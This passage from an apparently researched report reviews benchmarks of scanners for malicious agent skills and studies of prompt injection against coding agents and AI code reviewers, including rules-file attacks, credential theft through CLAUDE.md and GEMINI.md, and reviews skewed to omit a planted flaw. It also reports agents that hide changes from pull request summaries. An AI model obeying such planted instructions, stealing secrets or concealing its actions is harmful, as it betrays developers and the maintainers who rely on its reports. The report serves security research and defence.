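This narrowness changes the ranking. On these 703 skills alone, VirusTotal's recall is 87.9% and Snyk's is 77.2%, while AI-Infra-Guard's falls to 74.0%. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only three of the 33 that stole credentials directly. Roughly 618 of its 851 detections in the whole benchmark came from these registry skills, so its recall on everything else was about 7%. Its overall recall of 21.6% averages the two results, so it depends on how many skills the team chose to generate.

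The count also overstates the number of distinct cases. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates from the 703, leaving 193. They confirmed 148 of these as malicious, judged 19 harmless and classed the rest as risky or unclear. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, a separate and confusingly named collection, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced the full 3,944 to 3,430 distinct skills. Both reductions removed about 510 skills, so nearly all of the repetition is probably in the registry part. Whether a scanner catches or misses a repeated skill, the result is counted once for every copy.

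### Borrowed tools and joint verdicts

MalSkillBench tested existing tools, five scanners for malicious packages and six detectors for prompt injection, on the same skills to see whether either kind could identify the malicious ones.

Some of these tools flag almost everything. The package scanner OSSGadget caught 97.3% of the malicious skills but also flagged 3,587 of the 4,000 harmless ones. The prompt injection detector DataSentinel caught 99.7% of the malicious skills and flagged 3,979 harmless ones, and Attention Tracker, another detector, flagged every skill in the benchmark. Other tools flag few skills of either kind. GuardDog, a package scanner, flagged 49 harmless skills and caught 15.4% of the malicious ones, and the detector Llama Guard 3 flagged six harmless skills and caught 12.9% of the malicious ones.

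The team paired package scanners, built for code, with prompt injection detectors, built for prose, to see whether each would catch what the other missed. Counting a skill as malicious when either tool flagged it raised recall, to 100% in several pairs, but those pairs also flagged nearly all the harmless skills. Requiring both tools to flag it eliminated false alarms in some pairs, but their recall was 5% or less. Adding one tool of each kind to Sentry's full mode or AI-Infra-Guard, and requiring all three to flag a skill, cut the false positive rate to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but recall fell to about 36%.

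These tools share the weakness that Snyk criticised in word-matching scanners, because each checks its part of the skill without taking the skill's purpose into account. Combining their verdicts can't fix this. Suppose a backup skill and a spelling checker contain the same script, which sends files to an outside server, and the same instruction to run it on the whole project folder. A package scanner checks the script, and a prompt injection detector checks the instruction. If each tool gives both skills the same verdict, any rule that combines the verdicts must also treat the skills alike, even though the instruction fits only the backup skill's stated task.

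Prompt injection detectors have just as much trouble with instruction files such as AGENTS.md. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of five detectors on 100 harmless instruction files from public repositories and a malicious copy of each. A coding agent that trusted a malicious copy could be led to use a package the attacker controlled.

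| Detector | Malicious files missed (of 100) | Harmless files flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100 | 3 |
| DataSentinel | 49 | 16 |
| PromptGuard | 46 | 5 |
| PIShield | 21 | 11 |
| PromptArmor | 20 | 34 |

PromptArmor, which asks GPT-5 for a judgement, missed the fewest attacks and raised the most false alarms. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the files themselves, which consist of instructions to an agent even when they are harmless. The request to run the full test suite is one such instruction. DataSentinel flagged 16% of the harmless files here but over 99% of the harmless skills in MalSkillBench, so a false positive rate measured on one kind of document is a poor guide to the rate on another.

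### When malicious skills are rare

Half of the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious. In a real registry the share is far smaller, and this changes what an alarm means. A registry survey that Yang and colleagues cite confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. Let $\pi$ be the share of skills that are malicious, $r$ the scanner's recall and $f$ its false positive rate. The probability that a flagged skill is malicious is then

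$P = \dfrac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$.

If about 160 of 100,000 skills were malicious, Sentry's full mode would catch about 157 of them and wrongly flag about 23,400 harmless ones, so only one alarm in 150 would be real. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need nearly 2,000 hours to check them all. VirusTotal would catch 34 or 35 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 100 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in four would be real.

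About three of the 76,500 skills that Sentry passed would be malicious, compared with one in 625 before scanning. A clean Sentry result is therefore considerable reassurance, if the scanner's recall holds up outside the benchmark. VirusTotal would let through about 125 malicious skills, and about one in 800 of the skills it passed would still be malicious, so a clean result from it provides little reassurance. For half of Sentry's alarms to be real at the same recall, its false positive rate would have to fall from 23.4% to about 0.16%.

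These figures depend on uncertain inputs. If the 160 malicious skills resembled the ones from public registries, VirusTotal would catch about 140, and more than half of its alarms would be real. Its false positive rate also rests on only four skills, too few for a precise estimate. That rate may be too low, because ClawHub's screening includes VirusTotal, according to Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026). Skills that VirusTotal flags may have been removed before the team picked its harmless ones. The survey's 0.16% counts only confirmed cases, so the true share could be higher. Even at 1%, only about one in 25 of Sentry's alarms would be real.

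### Newer scanners and unfamiliar skills

By November 2026 the trade-off had improved somewhat. Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven collections, including MalSkillBench. Cisco's scanner with a language model had a recall of 88% to 95%, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged 17% to 18% of the harmless skills. It had wrongly flagged 36.6% in MalSkillBench, but the skills differed too, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the newer version of the scanner. Skill-vetter, a set of written instructions that has a coding agent inspect a skill's files, performed best overall. With the model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. Among the 100,000 skills in the example, it would catch about 149 malicious skills and raise about 6,300 false alarms, so about one alarm in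 43 would be real.

The largest group of the detectors' false alarms, 36%, concerned access to credentials or local settings. One detector blocked a telephone skill for sending an access key to the service that had issued it, which is how logging in normally works. Another 10% came from ordinary instructions that a detector misclassified as prompt injection.

Detectors that use only rules missed malicious skills mostly because they failed to find the malicious part. In 64% to 90% of their misses, detectors with a language model found it but rated it too low to block the skill or later dismissed it. Some of these errors can therefore be fixed without a better model. When the researchers added guidance to skill-vetter on which findings to keep and which to drop, its combined score for precision and recall rose in eight of nine tests.

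The ninth test shows that a scanner's detection rate can fall sharply on a new collection. Skill-vetter running on Qwen3.6 had caught 93.0% of malicious skills on the other seven collections. On SkillSafetyBench, which had played no part in the earlier work, the same combination missed about 109 of 154, even before the change. Verdicts on a single skill can also be unstable. Over three identical runs on the distinct registry skills from MalSkillBench, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 32% of the skills and Cisco's scanner on 2%. *ClawHub Security Signals* documents that scanners also disagree with one another about skills on ClawHub.

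Trained classifiers also have trouble with skills from unfamiliar sources. In MaliciousSkillBench, Wang and colleagues merged skills from 11 public collections and trained simple text classifiers on some of them. When the test skills came from the same collections as the training skills, the best classifier wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless ones. On collections it had not seen, it wrongly flagged 62.4%, though it still caught 95.6% of the malicious ones. On the same unseen collections, two of three scanners with fixed rules caught 2.5% or less of the malicious skills, and the third caught 25.3% but flagged 49.9% of the harmless ones. The scanners received only each skill's main text, so they could not find harmful code in separate scripts. *SkillGate* (2026) also reports false positive rates of 17.4% and 50.4% for two existing scanners on a set where 9.1% of the skills were malicious.

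In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the same merged collection. They measured the share of harmless skills each detector flagged when its threshold was low enough to catch 99% of the malicious ones. When tested with new attacks from familiar collections, SkillScreen flagged 22.6% of harmless skills. General-purpose models simply asked for a judgement flagged at least 87%, because their scores were too coarse to set a fine threshold. On unfamiliar collections, SkillScreen's figure rose to 50.5%.

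In one of those collections, the harmless and malicious skills come from a single template and differ only in the commands they contain. SkillScreen flagged all 90 harmless skills along with all 90 malicious ones, whereas GPT-5.5 read the commands and flagged none of the harmless ones. SkillScreen had apparently learned what malicious skills tend to look like, which helps only when harmless skills look different. Huang and colleagues conclude that training needs harmless examples from more sources.

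### The limits of generated samples

The generated skills in MalSkillBench cover attacks that are rare or absent in registries. Without them, the benchmark would not have shown how little VirusTotal catches beyond malware delivery. But they can't show how common each attack is, because the researchers chose the mix. A different mix would change the overall recall of every scanner in the table.

They also can't show how well a scanner would detect malicious skills by other authors. One model wrote all the generated skills, using published malware and prompt injections that scanner developers may know well. The harmless skills came from many people on ClawHub, so differences in style could help a scanner tell the two groups apart, although this matters less for tools that never trained on the benchmark. Some labels are also wrong. Yang and colleagues sampled 150 of the generated skills labeled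 malicious and found two with nothing malicious in their files. They found these while examining skills that detectors had passed, so there may be others among the skills that detectors flagged.

The generator revised a skill only when it failed to work, not when a scanner caught it. Real attackers can do both, since many of these scanners are public. Trail of Bits tested several scanners against its own skills and concluded that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills. High recall on a fixed set doesn't contradict this, because the skills in the set aren't revised to evade the scanner.

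A passed check also doesn't establish how dangerous a skill is to a particular user. OpenCode ran each skill in a container, with one request and no person watching. Another agent might refuse the same instruction, ask for permission first or have no access to anything worth stealing.

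## How often coding assistants follow planted instructions in tests

A planted instruction that reviewers and scanners miss does harm only if an agent acts on it. Researchers usually report how often this happens as an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attack reaches its goal. Published rates for coding agents range from 0% to 84%. Both the models and the tests vary, so a rate means little without a description of how the test was set up.

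### Instructions in a rules file

The highest figure comes from *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test framework called AIShellJack. The paper was published in September 2025 and revised in April 2026, but the products it tested date from mid-2025. Several generations of models have followed, so the rates describe only the versions tested.

The agent trusted a rules file, which developers often download from public collections. Liu and colleagues paired each of five real rules files with a public project and added one of 314 planted instructions. The instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real intruders have used. Some only gathered information about the machine, while others searched for credentials or created new user accounts. The agent then received an ordinary request to reorganise the code according to the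 rules file. Auto-approval was on, so its commands ran without anyone confirming them.

In Cursor's Auto mode, where Cursor picks the model, the attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of runs, depending on the project. The team also compared products and models on one project.

| Product | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen by Cursor | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) |
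| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was more than 30 points lower in Copilot than in Cursor, and Claude 4 Sonnet's was 17 points lower. These rates therefore depend on the harness as well as the model.

The definition of success was generous. A program compared the agent's commands with the expected one and could count a success when only a fifth of the parts matched. Two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 runs by hand and found that the program had classified 99.1% of the attacks correctly, but that only 89.6% of the successful ones had carried out the harmful action in full. If that share also applies to the highest success rate, 84.1%, then about 75% of those attacks were carried out in full.

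Success rates also varied by type of action. Across the five projects in Auto mode, instructions to gather information about the machine succeeded 91.1% of the time, perhaps because such commands are also part of normal development work. The rate was 68.2% for accessing credentials and 55.6% for exfiltration. The exfiltration figure is the most relevant to data theft, but it is based on only 45 runs.

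In a small side test with 20 of the instructions, the wording of the developer's request made little difference, and 15 to 19 attacks succeeded with each wording. Changing the planted text had a much larger effect, with the number of successful attacks ranging from 0 to 19. Liu and colleagues also tried planted text that asked the agent to write the harmful step into the project's code, and the code contained it in 277 of 314 runs. Restricting the agent's command tool would therefore not be enough, because a developer may later run the code.

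### The same planted code, different requests

For *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues planted code in 20 public repositories, using two ways of placing it. They also varied what the developer asked the agent to do, how the request was phrased and which skills or rules the agent had, for a total of 1,920 runs of Codex with the model GPT-5.4. They counted an attack as successful when a test server received a secret they had left on the machine.

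The planted material was malicious code in a build or test file, with no instruction in ordinary language. Much like the 0DIN demonstration, this tests whether agents run a stranger's code, so its rates are not prompt injection rates. It is still the best evidence on how much the developer's request matters.

| Task | Where the code was | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
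| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 41.1% to 50.0% |
| Install and build the project | Build configuration | 24.9% | 21.2% to 28.9% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 11.9% to 18.2% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 6.4% to 11.5% |

Three of the tasks used test files, so their planted code was comparable, but it succeeded more than five times as often when the developer asked for a test run as when they asked for a bug fix. (The paper reports a 4.5-fold difference, but its figures give 5.3.) An agent asked to run the tests will normally execute the file, while one fixing a bug may never need to. The installation task used a different file, which could explain some of its difference from the others.

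Agents also warned the user less often when running tests. In a closer comparison of the two riskiest tasks, they gave warnings in 30.9% of installation runs and 8.2% of test runs, although they opened the planted file in most runs of both kinds. Zhu and colleagues think that agents treat a build configuration as something to inspect and a test file as something to execute. The transcripts they describe fit this explanation, but the two tasks also used different files, which may account for some of the gap.

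The phrasing of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, vague requests cut the odds of a successful attack by about 29%, with a confidence interval that only just excludes no effect. The paper gives two incompatible explanations for this. In one passage, the agent explores more and discovers the planted code, while in another it does less and never reaches it. The one example described in detail supports the second explanation. Given a terse request, the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and ran two test commands instead of six.

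Adding explicit security rules made the agent warn users more often but did not clearly reduce the thefts, often because the warning came after the code had run. Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Running the tests was the most dangerous task in every combination, though the overall rates were lowest in Claude Code.

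A single rate for Codex would hide most of the variation between tasks. The average over the four tasks is 23.5%, which weights them equally because the researchers ran each one equally often. With the same results, the rate would be 14.5% for a developer who uses the agent for bug fixes 70% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other tasks, and 45.5% for an automated job that only runs tests.

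This seems to conflict with AIShellJack's side test, where changing the request made little difference. The likely explanation is that Cursor's agent found and read the rules file whatever the developer asked for, while Codex executed the planted test code only if its task led it to that code. If so, an instruction in AGENTS.md would be a risk in nearly every session, while one in a rarely opened file would be a risk mainly during tasks that lead an agent to open it.

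### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

AIShellJack used one fixed template for its main tests. The security company Gray Swan instead let people revise failed attacks, in a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool that it ran with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

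The competition had 41 scenarios, 15 of them for coding agents. In the coding scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of content that an outsider could plausibly supply, such as a code comment, a configuration file or a pull request description. The agent worked in a copy of a real open-source project, and the harmful action was related to its task, such as inserting a hidden weakness into the code instead of fixing a bug. The attack success rate was 2.51% for coding agents, compared with 3.13% for agents that operate a computer through its screen and 4.82% for agents that use other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding conversations, which they based on real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training more closely.

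Participants could see the conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger, which is more than most real attackers would know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. This is too strong, because other parts of the design lowered the rates. Most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final reply also concealed what had happened, even though stealing a key does harm whether or not the agent mentions it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the check on its reply. For Claude Opus 4.5, the concealment requirement excluded roughly three-quarters of the harmful actions from the count.

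The count of attempts also includes every draft that a participant tried out. Participants submitted only about 67,600 attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded, four times the rate for all attempts. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one attack succeeded in all 37.

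Some attacks also worked on models other than their original target. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One group of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A team that uses several assistants therefore can't assume that an attack that fails on one will fail on the others, or that the models' vulnerabilities are independent.

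According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the competition with newer models in further rounds up to August 2026, followed by a three-week contest on the harnesses that companies sell. That contest should come closer to real use, because a product's harness may block an action that the model attempts.

### Developers' figures for newer models

AI companies publish some of their own results in system cards, which are released with a model and describe its testing. The coding rates in these cards are far below AIShellJack's.

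VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment failed, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. A developer whose agent also controls a browser or desktop can't rely on the coding result.

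The zero did not carry over to later coding tests either. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives the system card's coding results against an adaptive attacker, with 200 attempts per scenario. The attack success rate was 0.41% for the new model and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so its higher rate is more likely due to a harder test than to a weaker model. Results from different system cards are comparable only if the scenarios and the attacker stayed the same.

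In July 2026, Anthropic reported that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder covered the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but the sample is small enough that the same attacker might still succeed in up to about 2% of similar scenarios. On a broader Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, which suggests that a gap of a few tenths of a point means little.

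These are not the newest models. Anthropic tested prompt injection again for its September release, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for that release, finds that resistance to indirect injection had improved. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, also has a section on prompt injection in agents.

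The trend is probably real, though developers run many of these tests themselves and can train against the attacks they know. Gray Swan gave each participating company the competition's attacks on its own models for that purpose. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI lists this problem, known as evaluation awareness, as a limitation of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra, and it could affect injection tests too.

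In *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, the security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, and the benchmark does not test coding, but one verified success is enough to refute a claim that a model is immune.

### Why the rates are so far apart

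AIShellJack's lowest rate, 41.1%, is about 16 times the competition's rate for coding. Newer models explain part of the gap. Much of the rest may come from where the text was placed and how much authority the harness gave it. AIShellJack put its instructions in a file meant to direct the agent, and in the main tests the developer's request told the agent to follow that file. The competition put the text in content that the agent was only supposed to work on. Models trained on an instruction hierarchy learn to give such content less weight. No experiment here changed the location while keeping the model, wording and task the same, so how much of the gap this explains is unknown.

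AIShellJack and *Beyond the Payload* both let the agent act without approval, so their results show what happens when nobody intervenes. In a harness that requires approval or has no network access, the model may follow planted instructions just as often but cause harm less often.

The studies also define a successful attack differently. AIShellJack could count a partly matching command, *Beyond the Payload* counted an attack only if the secret reached the server, and the competition usually required concealment as well. If an agent starts to send a key, fails to connect and tells the developer, the run could be a success under the first definition and a failure under the other two.

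### From one attempt to many

A low rate per attempt can still add up to a high risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$P_n = 1 - (1 - p)^n$.

| Chance per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition) | 7.2% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
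| 2.5% (coding scenarios in the competition) | 31.6% | 92.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition) | 73.6% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Published results show that real attempts aren't independent. If they were, a 17.8% success rate per attempt against Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface would make at least one success within 200 attempts almost certain, but the actual rate was 78.6%. The competition shows the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios if spread evenly. At a uniform 0.5% success rate, attacks should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13.

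The simplest explanation is that scenarios differ in vulnerability. Suppose that 78.6% of the graphical scenarios were vulnerable, with a 22.6% chance of success per attempt, and the rest were safe. The average success rate would be 17.8% for one attempt and would level off at 78.6% by 200 attempts, matching both published figures. The true pattern is surely less tidy, but this example shows why the formula can exaggerate the risk from repeated attempts.

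It also makes it hard to extrapolate from a few attempts. The 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts could mean that each attempt has about a 0.13% chance of success in every scenario, so at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed about 74% of the time. Or it could mean that 2% of the scenarios are weak and the rest are safe, so further attempts would barely raise the rate. Developers could settle this by publishing results for each scenario at several numbers of attempts.

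The formula can also understate the risk, because attackers learn which attacks work. Several models in the competition began to fail more often after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and reused it. The rate per attempt includes participants' failed drafts, but someone attacking a real project would prefer to publish a text that had already worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

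In a supply chain attack, many agents may read the same planted text, and each reading is another attempt. If 1,000 agents read it and the average chance of success is 0.5%, the expected number of compromised machines is five, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if most of those agents use the same model and harness, the attempts will tend to succeed or fail together. Most planted texts might then compromise no machines, while an occasional one compromises hundreds.

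## AI reviewers tested in live build pipelines

AIShellJack and the public competition left open how much the location of planted text matters. An experiment on AI code reviewers tests this directly.

An AI code reviewer is a coding agent that runs inside a project's CI/CD pipeline. GitHub runs a project's workflows on temporary machines in response to events in the repository, such as a new pull request. A workflow can pass the proposed change to the agent, which then posts a review. The machine usually holds credentials, such as a token that lets the workflow act on the repository and a key for calling the model.

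An AI reviewer can understand a planted instruction, which a static analyser can't, so it could warn the project's maintainers. But it can also obey the instruction, which makes the review itself a way to attack the project. A developer's assistant normally loads an AGENTS.md file that somebody has already accepted into the project, whereas an AI reviewer works on changes that nobody has accepted yet. In a fully automated setup, an outsider can start the reviewer by opening a pull request, and no person approves what it does.

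### Eleven attacks on real workflows

Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues ran prompt injection attacks on GitHub's real infrastructure for *GitInject*, a paper they published in June 2026 and revised in November.

1. The framework created a new public repository with the workflow, some source code and the credentials the workflow needed.
2. It opened a pull request or an issue containing the planted text.
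3. GitHub started the workflow, and the agent did its job on a real machine.
4. The framework checked the outcome and deleted the repository.

The researchers owned every repository and paid for every run. A program detected thefts by checking GitHub to see whether a credential had appeared where an outsider could read it. Planted text can't influence that check. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether a review had left out a flaw, then checked all its verdicts by hand.

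The researchers tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline in five workflows. Of the eleven attacks, five tried to steal credentials, four tried to corrupt a review, one asked for a list of the owner's private repositories, and one ran up the owner's bill. Not every attack suits every workflow, so the researchers tested 23 pairings of attack and workflow, running each five times per model. Fifteen worked against at least one model. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

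The attack that runs up the owner's bill worked in all four workflows where the team tried it, but it is the least alarming of the attacks. It makes the agent read and write far more than the task requires, which costs about $1.11 per pull request, or $0.32 if the model refuses. A hundred such pull requests would cost the owner at most $111.

### The same instruction in a description and in a file

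The central comparison keeps the model, the workflow and the instruction the same and changes only where the instruction is placed. It is either in the pull request's description or in an instruction file that the pull request adds (CLAUDE.md for Claude, AGENTS.md for Codex and GEMINI.md for Google's Gemini CLI).

Before the review starts, the job downloads the project as it would look after the merge, including the new file. The harness then loads the file like any other project guidance. Gemini CLI treats it as trusted project memory, and Anthropic's review action prompts the model to always read and follow it. The process does not distinguish a file the owner wrote from one a stranger just proposed. Isbarov and colleagues therefore describe the file as having operator-level trust.

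| Model | Attacks that worked from a description or issue | Attacks that worked from an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
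| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

(The table leaves out the attack on the bill and the Cline workflow.)

Six of the nine models refused every request placed in a description or an issue, but four of those six followed both instruction files. The contrast was sharpest for a request for the Gemini API key, which failed in all five runs on each of the three Gemini models when it was in the description and succeeded in all five on each when it was in GEMINI.md.

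Rank in the instruction hierarchy probably doesn't fully explain why GPT-5 followed the project guidance file but ignored the description. Codex presents the file as a user message, and the tested workflow also puts the description in the user's request. How the harness presents them may matter more than their rank, since it presents the file as guidance for the agent and the description as part of the material under review.

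Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from their companies, resisted both files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini tested, obeyed both. Better training may be making models more resistant, but Isbarov and colleagues don't claim a trend from two attacks per model, and their results don't show why Claude and GPT-5.4 refused. All nine models now have successors, so the table is better evidence of how the weakness works than of how common it is today.

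The theft of the Gemini key also depended on a risky choice by the project. When a pull request comes from a fork, an outsider's copy of the repository, GitHub's default trigger withholds the project's stored secrets from the job. The researchers made the key available by switching Google's example workflow to another trigger, which Google documents with a security warning. They ran the other GitHub workflows as the vendors publish them. The default trigger would not have exposed the key to a fork, but the researchers argue that the riskier one is the natural choice for anyone who wants automatic reviews of strangers' work.

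### Reviews that leave out a flaw

Some attacks change a review's conclusions without sending any secret off the machine. One pull request added a security module with a deliberate flaw, along with a CLAUDE.md file containing a plausible rule about which findings were outside the reviewer's scope. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent, but when it was present, Claude described the flawed code as properly handled and raised only points unrelated to security. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did this in all five runs, and Opus 4.7 did it in none.

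Maintainers would find this hard to notice, because they don't know what the review would otherwise have contained. Real projects do divide reviews between teams, so the rule looks as normal as the request to run the full test suite. A person who reads the whole diff can still see both the flaw and the new instruction file, and OWASP's advice to flag every pull request that touches such a file would draw attention to it. The danger is greatest where a project merges on the agent's approval alone, or where a busy maintainer skims a change because the agent found nothing.

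The agent that writes a change can also mislead reviewers. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the company's security testers used a compromised software library to write an AGENTS.md file into a project. Codex followed the file's instructions, adding a delay to the program and leaving the change out of its pull request summary. The attacker's code was already running on the machine, so the injection helped the attacker hide changes more than gain access. A reviewer who relied on the summary would have missed the delay, though the diff still showed it.

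Some products also have a second model review an agent's commands before they run. PromptArmor reports that OpenAI's "Approve-for-me" reviewer let Codex install a malicious package with elevated privileges after Codex read one hidden line in an issue filed by an outsider. PromptArmor doesn't call this a vulnerability, because users choose to delegate the decision. But the incident shows that a second model is not an independent check if the same text can influence both models.

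### The same attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face

Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab, another code-hosting platform, and on Hugging Face, which mainly hosts AI models and datasets.

| Attack and location | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted review, CLAUDE.md | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Corrupted review, description | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
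| Stolen token, CLAUDE.md | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Stolen token, description | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The instruction file worked everywhere, as expected if the cause is the harness loading it. On Hugging Face, the description could also expose the token. The researchers suspect that the agent there doesn't separate the description from its operator's guidance, but didn't examine it closely enough to confirm this. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results don't apply to GitLab's own agent, Duo.

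### What five runs can establish

Five runs are very few. If an attack fails in all $n$ runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true success rate, is

$p_{\max} = \dfrac{z^2}{n + z^2}$, with $z \approx 1.96$.

For $n = 5$ this gives an upper limit of 43.4%, so an attack that failed in all five runs could still have a true success rate that high. If it succeeded in all five, the true rate could be as low as 56.6%. To bring the upper limit below 5%, the researchers would have needed 73 failures in a row for each combination of attack, workflow and model.

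On GitHub, each of the more than 50 combinations succeeded in either all five trials or none. If even five of them had a true success rate of 20%, the chance that none of those five would give a mixed result would be below 1%. Most of the true rates are therefore probably close to 0% or 100%, at least for the exact text tested.

The team had a model reword two attacks ten times each and tested the results on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 rewordings worked when placed in CLAUDE.md and failed when placed in the description, so the original phrasing doesn't explain the difference. But the model was asked only for paraphrases, and a real attacker writing text to overcome a refusal could succeed more often.

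### Where simulated pipelines went wrong

Most earlier benchmarks give a model simulated tools that return prepared answers. Isbarov and colleagues rebuilt ten attack tasks in three of these benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, to see whether they predict what happens in a real pipeline. They could compare 69 combinations of task, model and request across all three simulators and the live system. In the live system, the attack succeeded in 14 of the 69.

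The simulators underestimated some attacks and overestimated others. In six tasks, the attack failed in simulation whatever the model did, because it relied on things that exist only on a real build machine, such as a token that the download step leaves behind. Two other attacks worked in simulation, but the sandbox or network restrictions blocked them on the real machine. The researchers picked these eight tasks because they expected the simulators to get them wrong, so the comparison shows that simulators can mislead but not how often they do.

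A ninth attack targeted a workflow that passed the logs of failed tests to Claude for repair. Text planted in the logs led Claude to move a release tag, which marks the code that users receive, to an unreviewed version. This worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When the team repeated it from an outsider's account, GitHub never started the workflow, because a pull request from a fork can't meet one of the workflow's conditions. A simulation would have wrongly reported a severe vulnerability that outsiders could exploit.

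### Defences and their costs

The team then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, all of which had worked without any defence. They also gave the agent five legitimate review tasks to measure how much each defence interfered with legitimate reviews.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Legitimate tasks completed (of 5) | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
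| None | 9 | 5 | Everything |
| Don't leave the job's GitHub token in the project folder | 6 | 5 | Corrupted reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the bill |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 | Corrupted reviews, the bill |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 | 4 | Both attacks from the description, the bill |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 | Instruction files that the project has already merged |
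| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 | Everything, though the agent can't merge by itself |
| First three defences together | 2 | 4 | Corrupted review from the description, the bill |
| First three plus trusted authors only | 0 | 3 | Instruction files that the project has already merged |

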